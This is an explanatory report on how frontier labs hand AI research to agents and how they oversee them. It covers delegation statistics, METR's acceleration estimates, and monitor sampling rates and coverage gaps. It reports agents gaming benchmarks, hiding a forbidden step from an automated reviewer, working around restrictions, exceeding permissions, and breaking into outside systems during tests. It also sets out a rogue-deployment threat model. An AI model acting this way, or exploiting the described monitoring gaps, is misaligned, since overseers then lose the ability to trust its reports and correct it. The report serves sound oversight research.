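A follow-up project did count the attempts, which came to 1,601 proposed training methods in all. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each kind, five agents proposed methods, tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU, and shared their results.

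The researchers designed this project with the earlier cheating in mind. They chose several benchmarks for each behaviour and kept another hidden from the agents. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. Another AI model compared this paper with the code and could block the method.

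The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. They also beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is stronger evidence of useful results than the April project produced, although the agents worked on problems that already had good benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents found a better method for all seven behaviours that these ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate experiment, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

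An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated the benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

Some attempts fell into more than one group. None became a method that the researchers reported as a success. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor would have missed any that the agents hid well. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

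Finally, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

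This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than the other experiments, but the agent could only create data, and people had chosen the ten behaviours and the automated audit that measured them. The 65% may be too high, because the agent was trying to improve its score on that same audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

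### Who held each decision

| Decision | AlphaEvolve | AI Scientist-v2 | Darwin Gödel Machine | Autoresearch | April 2026 weak-to-strong project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and score | User | Researchers set the theme; software chooses the question and measures | Researchers | User, with a fixed scoring file | Researchers |
| Data | User | Mostly software, using public data sets | Researchers | Fixed by the tool's developer | Researchers |
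| Search space | Any code change the user permits | Any experiment the system can code | Any change to the agent's own code | Any change to the training file | Any method the agents can code |
| Proposing candidates | Software | Software; researchers choose among its ideas | Software | Software | Software, from starting points people suggest |
| Judging results | Evaluator ranks; people check some important results | Software ranks within a run; researchers choose the paper and inspect its code | Benchmark ranks; researchers look for cheating | Software keeps or discards each change; user can review | Server scores; researchers disqualify cheating and test on new data |
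| Release or scaling-up | People | People | People | People | People |

The August 2026 study differed from the April project in two of these rows. The agents built their own training data, and an AI model rather than a person approved each method before it ran.

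## How much model-building work the frontier labs hand to AI, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project and its August 2026 study were experiments on specific problems that researchers chose. Agents also do much of the ordinary work of building large models, such as writing code, starting training runs and finding out why a run crashed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of this work they hand to agents, but the figures don't measure how much people supervise it.

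### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and examined records from its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

Staff explained that they usually worked back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially when the work was complex or the stakes were high. The question was also ambiguous. Some people may have taken full delegation to mean no checking, while others may have included work they checked lightly.

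They were most willing to delegate tasks that were repetitive, self-contained or easy to check, and code they planned to throw away. They kept for themselves high-level planning and design decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen its problem.

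Over six months, the number of actions Claude Code typically took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20, and the share of its use that went to designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10%. Some staff were therefore already delegating part of the design work that others kept for themselves, although planning a piece of code is a much smaller decision than choosing what to research.

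### Who writes the code

Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September it wrote more than 90%, according to the company's securities filing, cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

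The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but exaggerates how much work people have handed over. An engineer who describes a function in one paragraph and receives 200 lines of code has still decided what the function should do.

The volume of code is an even poorer guide to progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not be measured in exactly the same way, but both are far larger than the change in how fast Anthropic's models improve, which outside evaluators estimate at about a factor of two.

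Staff estimates of their own productivity lie between these numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also questions the estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and suggests that a third party survey or interview the staff instead.

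METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions (METR, 2026). METR's previous research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In one study, experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

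### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure covering all AI research and development. The company sampled tasks from this work, sorted them, and had Claude models rate how far AI had taken over each one. The levels it reports, such as "AI collaborates" and "AI leads", match those on Epoch AI's scale.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous. Between 64% and 74% was therefore at the "AI collaborates" level, where the AI does large pieces under close direction. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once.

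These results are consistent with the 2025 survey. A person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads, and many of the staff who answered the survey would not have called that full delegation. If full delegation means that nobody needs to check the work, the comparable figure in the index is the share of fully autonomous work, which was zero.

The Claude models rating Claude's work may score it too highly. If they do so by the same amount every month, the increase since February is more reliable than the 26% itself. Human raters would also struggle with some cases, because "collaborates" and "leads" differ in how much direction a person gave, and some of that direction may never be written down.

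Ratings of separate tasks also don't show who is leading a whole line of research. Suppose a team runs a 20-task project to test whether a new training data filter improves a model. Claude leads 18 of the tasks, including writing the filter, training small models and comparing the scores. A person does the other two, choosing the question and deciding after the first results whether to continue. Claude has led 90% of the tasks, but the person has made the two decisions that the rest of the project depends on.

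A project can score low on the index even when Claude's work has a large effect on it. For example, Claude might lead only the analysis of the first experiment, and the index would record the project as 5% AI-led. But if Claude makes a mistake in that analysis and the team trusts its conclusion, the team could spend the next month on a bad idea.

The AI-led share can also rise without people giving up any work. If a team still does its usual 74 tasks and Claude takes on 26 more that nobody had time for, Claude leads 26% of the total. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work thought a person would have needed four years to do it, so people would probably never have made the fixes by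 hand.

### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI measures delegation by how long its agents run. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. In a November report, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI put the ratio at 5.7.

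eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that a ratio of 3.1 means 24.8 hours of agent time for each person's eight-hour workday. The count includes agents running in parallel and any subagents they start. Because it measures effort rather than results, ten agents that all try the same failed approach for an hour add ten hours, and an agent that learns to finish a task in half the time adds less than before.

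Agent use also varies greatly between people. OpenAI's median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two or three agents working around the clock for each person.

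OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share.

This is some evidence that people kept doing the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while its code may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

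Agents' growing role in monitoring and technical help also affects supervision. A researcher who watches her own training run learns how it behaves, and she may learn less if an agent watches it for her. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents may give faster answers, but the sessions also gave a second person a chance to notice something odd about an experiment.

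### How often people had to step in

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people still had to steer the agents, especially on harder work. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

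Small clarifications and rescues from serious mistakes count equally as interventions. If a task has no interventions, the agent may have needed no help, or the researcher may not have been watching. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may include those hardest to check.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted a session as a success only if Claude had clearly done the job without needing corrections. The companies define tasks and success differently, so the results can't show whose agents need less help.

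In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The engineer didn't have to suggest a method, but the goal was clear and it was easy to tell whether the fix worked. Much of the work staff were willing to delegate in 2025 had the same advantage.

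OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies produced all of these figures themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside view of a related question, whether handing work to AI has made models improve faster.

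METR's evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

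The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
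| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, so the lower figure could understate its progress. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. People outside the company cannot test those models.

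METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

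Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion.

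Two facts still support giving METR's judgement some weight. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they probably did not set out to find that result.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's account was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote privately that the true figure could plausibly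 exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What a doubling implies for each researcher

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it has probably sped up researchers by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

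Models improve because developers find better algorithms and because they train with more computing power. Suppose algorithms used to account for a share s of progress. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor k to double the total:

s × k + (1 − s) = 2, so k = 1 + 1/s.

k is 2.5 if s is two thirds, and 3 if s is one half. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

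Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour when computing stays the same. Getting two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

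Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour had an exponent of two thirds instead of one half, the four-to-nine range would fall to about three to five. Even the lower figures would matter for supervision, because a researcher who does five times as much work in the same hours has, on average, a fifth as long to look at each piece.

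### Choosing the next step in a project

Most of this evidence concerns work that people defined. To test whether Claude could also help decide where a project should go, Anthropic looked at coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had sent the session off course for a while.

Anthropic showed different Claude models a researcher's session up to a certain point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 cases, chance typically moves each percentage by about four points, so the improvement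 is probably real.

Anthropic chose moments when a researcher's decision had gone badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and ten lead to detours. A model that does better on six of those ten might still do worse on most of the other 90. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is uneven and uses the human choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time. The judge also had to guess how well Claude's suggestions would have worked, since nobody carried them out.

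### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided both problems by having people and models run complete projects under the same conditions. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts, and recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task. The people and models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made little difference.

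Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much of that time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours ÷ model's processor hours.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because it compared the average of their attempts with the best human attempt at each task. But the experts, unlike researchers at AI companies, could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

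The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, so models were getting to good results sooner. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks also gave models clear feedback, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, and they might also have slowed down without them.

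Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Every component in those submissions already existed in published research. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required new components. The tasks also did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, because the researchers had already picked the problems.

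The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. A supervisor who sees only its final report may not know that the repeat runs are missing.

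## Who checks the agents' work inside the labs

At Anthropic and OpenAI, several people and automated systems can check an agent's work in addition to the researcher who reads its final report. The person who launched the agent can look at each action. Monitors, which are automated systems and usually AI models themselves, read agents' actions and block or flag some of them. One monitor can block an action as it happens, and another can read the transcript afterwards. An automated reviewer can inspect the finished code, and a human safety reviewer can examine the cases that look most serious. Many actions go through only one or two of these checks.

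Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the program that prepares text for training a model. The agent deletes a slow step that removes test questions from the training text. The program now runs much faster, but a model trained on its output will have seen some of the test questions and will score too high. The agent may have misunderstood the step, or it may have deleted it knowingly to meet the goal.

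### The person who launched the agent

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, so an engineer who reads the request carefully has a chance to stop an unwanted deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

Most requests are probably harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But an engineer who refuses only one request in 14 gets used to approving them, and the request for the deletion would look much like the earlier ones.

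Asking for permission also takes time. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session would be five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2), so a company has a strong reason to ask people less often.

Users who want fewer approval requests can run the agent in a sandbox, but they have to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They can also turn off all the requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

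In some cases no person launches the agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, where automatic reviews cover the routine work and people intervene only for exceptions. He said the company was pushing towards step 4, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

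Two OpenAI researchers have described reading less of the agents' work. Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Other teams may work differently.

### Monitors that can block an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, to decide which actions to allow and which to stop. A classifier doesn't get tired, so it checks the thousandth request as thoroughly as the first.

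A monitor that blocks actions has to avoid false alarms, because each one stops legitimate work. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts the agent ten times a day. With 1,000 such agents, people would have to sort out 10,000 wrongful blocks a day. Developers therefore tend to block only actions that look clearly dangerous and check doubtful ones later.

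A monitor would probably not flag the deletion in the example. The engineer had asked the agent to change that program, and removing a few lines is normal editing. Recognizing the problem would require knowing what the lines were for.

### Monitors that read transcripts later

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that checks its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reads each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. It looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with what the user wanted or the company's security and compliance rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time.

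OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. An agent running five-minute experiments could finish six more in that time.

The monitor had found agents that too readily tried to work around restrictions to finish a task, but OpenAI had not found any real cases of sabotage or agents pursuing hidden goals. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how well the monitor recognises such cases. A monitor built on the newest model may share the faults of the agents it checks, so OpenAI also has older models read the same sessions.

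Anthropic's later monitors check all traffic of some kinds and a sample of the rest. The security blog rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates from the company's August 2026 risk report. Some monitors receive only the model's output, while others also receive the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning from common agent programs | Output only | All |
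| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

In the example, the output would show the monitor that the agent deleted a step, but the monitor would usually also need the prompt to judge whether anyone had asked for that. Roughly half of the text from common agent programs passes at some point through a monitor that sees both the prompt and the output.

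Sampling works better against habits than against single events. If the deletion counts as a consequential action, there is a one in four chance that the fuller monitor reads it. If an agent makes ten such deletions and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance that it reads at least one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including any of the same ten deletions. The monitor must also recognise the problem, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that it detects any of the deletions.

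### Agents outside the monitoring

Both companies learned from their own evaluations that monitoring can't help with agents it doesn't cover. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had monitors that read the agents' reasoning but was not running them during those evaluations. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

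Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 of the transcripts for an investigation that METR published in August. They found that the agents had been trying to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. An outside team could therefore learn a good deal from the records, but only after the damage was done.

In Anthropic's case, a configuration error left some test machines connected to the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew until Anthropic added more monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped them find the problem sooner.

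Anthropic's first search for affected transcripts was incomplete. While collecting records for METR in August 2026, staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included an incident from January, about seven months earlier.

The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then read. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again, which suggests that the method worked for this type of problem. People could not have read that many transcripts. At ten minutes each, it would take about 1.5 million hours, or more than 750 years of full-time work for one person.

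Anthropic has since extended its later monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated training tasks, for several weeks. It added a classifier to these environments, designed so that training would not reward the model for avoiding it. Most of this training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until people can review them by hand. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

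### Automated code review

Once the agent in the example finishes, its change has to be merged into the company's shared code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude first reads every proposed change and looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects, whoever caused them. The monitors, by contrast, look for an agent doing something it shouldn't.

In a retrospective test of the reviewer, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. All of these bugs had got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks were in place at the time, so catching a third would have been a substantial improvement.

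The reviewer would also have missed about two thirds of the serious bugs. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026. If serious bugs are as common per line as before and the reviewer stops a third of them, more than five times as many still end up in use (8 × ⅔ ≈ 5.3). This estimate is rough because Claude's code may have fewer or more bugs per line than the code it replaced.

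Bugs that cause incidents on a public website are also easier to recognise than many research errors, because something fails and users complain. Deleting the step would cause no failure, and the first sign of it might be a welcome rise in test scores. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might misunderstand the step in the same way. A reviewer's value also depends on how many false warnings it gives, since engineers soon learn to ignore a tool that is often wrong.

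Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company can respond by slowing the agents down, hiring more reviewers, or accepting more code with only automated review.

### Fifty transcripts a week

People who work on safety rather than on the project make the last check. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. A second automated stage removes false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems then review about 50 of them.

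Pistillo and colleagues put these numbers together with Anthropic's estimate that the monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand. The total number of transcripts each week is then between

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.

Dividing by 50 gives one transcript read by a safety reviewer for every one to two million that agents produce, or at most 0.0001%. The figures come from two Anthropic documents that may not cover the same traffic, so this estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. If the flag rate counts only transcripts that the monitors check, the true share is smaller.

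The 50 are also only about one in 2,000 of the flagged cases. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about a day. Reading all 100,000 would take almost 17,000 hours a week, a full-time job for more than 400 people.

Reading a few carefully chosen transcripts is much better than reading a few at random. If one transcript in a million contained something serious, a person reading 50 random ones a week would need about 20,000 weeks, on average, to find one. The monitors could flag the same transcript for a reviewer within days.

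But the reviewers depend on the software to select the right transcripts. Suppose 100 of the week's transcripts contain something serious and the monitors flag 90 of them. Nobody reads the other ten. The second stage then has to find those 90 among 100,000 flags, and because people look at only 50, at least 40 of the serious cases the monitors caught will go unread that week. Reviewers could estimate how much the software misses by also reading some transcripts it had cleared, but serious cases are so rare that reviewers would need to read a great many transcripts or plant test cases among them.

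OpenAI appears to send a larger share of sessions to people for review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's March 2026 account that its monitor escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions. That is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share. The two companies may define a session differently, though, and a monitor that gives more false alarms would also escalate more.

Common definitions would make such comparisons more useful. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other leading labs could take the same measurements. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to its systems to monitor the figures for themselves.

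### Engineers who accept the work

Safety reviewers read one in a million transcripts. That figure excludes reading by the engineers and researchers who direct agents, correct them and decide whether to use what they produce. If these people read only one transcript in a thousand, they would read 50,000 to 100,000 a week, at least 1,000 times as many as the safety reviewers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report counts this informal monitoring during ordinary use as one of its safeguards, along with later monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes and security monitoring.

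Engineers have an advantage over the other checks because they know what the work is for. The engineer in the example is most likely to remember why the slow step existed, or to wonder why test scores have suddenly improved. But she sees only her own agents, so she can't spot a pattern across a thousand sessions. She also wants the task finished, so if the program runs faster and nothing breaks, she has little reason to open the transcript.

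There is no good public measure of how well this supervision works. Bodkin and colleagues point out that no frontier lab publishes figures on whether its staff understand what agents produce. The closest available figure is how often people intervene, but an intervention may mean that an engineer read the code and found a mistake, or only that she told the agent to try again after the program crashed.

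Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI developer's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Human review in open-source projects

Because the labs' code is private, Bodkin and colleagues collected data on 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. In these projects, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and other people can review it and comment on particular lines before the project accepts it.

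The researchers compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than the author formally reviewed it within eight weeks, excluding reviews by bots. They also counted how many comments people left per 1,000 changed lines. To keep a few long arguments from distorting the result, they counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each change.

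By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of all proposed changes had traces left by AI coding tools, such as a line crediting Claude Code or a submission from an agent's own account. The real share of AI-written changes must be higher, because some tools leave no traces and some projects remove the traces.

Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The researchers grouped 42 accounts with 300 or more changes accepted in a single quarter separately as "fleet operators".

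The table leaves out fleet operators. The last two rows follow from the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues give.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

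People were about as likely as before to review a change with no AI traces. They were somewhat less likely to review one with AI traces, but this gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of active contributors, so it may come from a few busy projects.

Comments per line fell much more. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without AI traces and 36% for changes with them. The margins of error are too small for chance to explain the fall.

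The two lower rows suggest that the decline is due more to larger changes than to fewer comments. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the average change grew by about two thirds, or more than doubled if it had AI traces.

Fewer comments per line can have harmless causes. The study counts computer-generated files, which nobody needs to discuss line by line, and a change that an AI tool has already checked may have fewer obvious mistakes for reviewers to point out. Reviewers may also discuss changes elsewhere. Most accepted changes had no line comments, and even for ordinary contributors, only 20% to 26% had any. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures as a sign of reduced attention but say that they can't prove poor understanding.

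The drop in review coverage is clearer among fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' accepted changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Part of the drop comes from projects that joined the data later, because the rate fell only to around 40% in projects that were active throughout. Over the same period, fleet operators' share of accepted changes grew from 5% to 15%. The researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone and did not check how much of their work came from AI.

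Across all three groups, the projects accepted about 4,000 changes a month without human review in early 2024 and about 16,000 in June 2026. The study covered more than twice as many projects by then, which explains much of the increase.

These results may not carry over to the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI pay people to review code and have strong automated reviewers, while many open-source reviewers are volunteers. But Anthropic's engineers have far more AI-written code to read than the maintainers of these projects. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, by having auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work.

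### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Review can become much less thorough before anything goes badly wrong. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR tried to establish how bad the consequences could be, given the agents and checks that existed in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored agents.

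METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, acting unnoticed and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent would need these skills to stay hidden from people looking for it.

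The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Most of this misconduct was closer to deleting an inconvenient step than to plotting an escape. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that, outside artificial tests, the organisation knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

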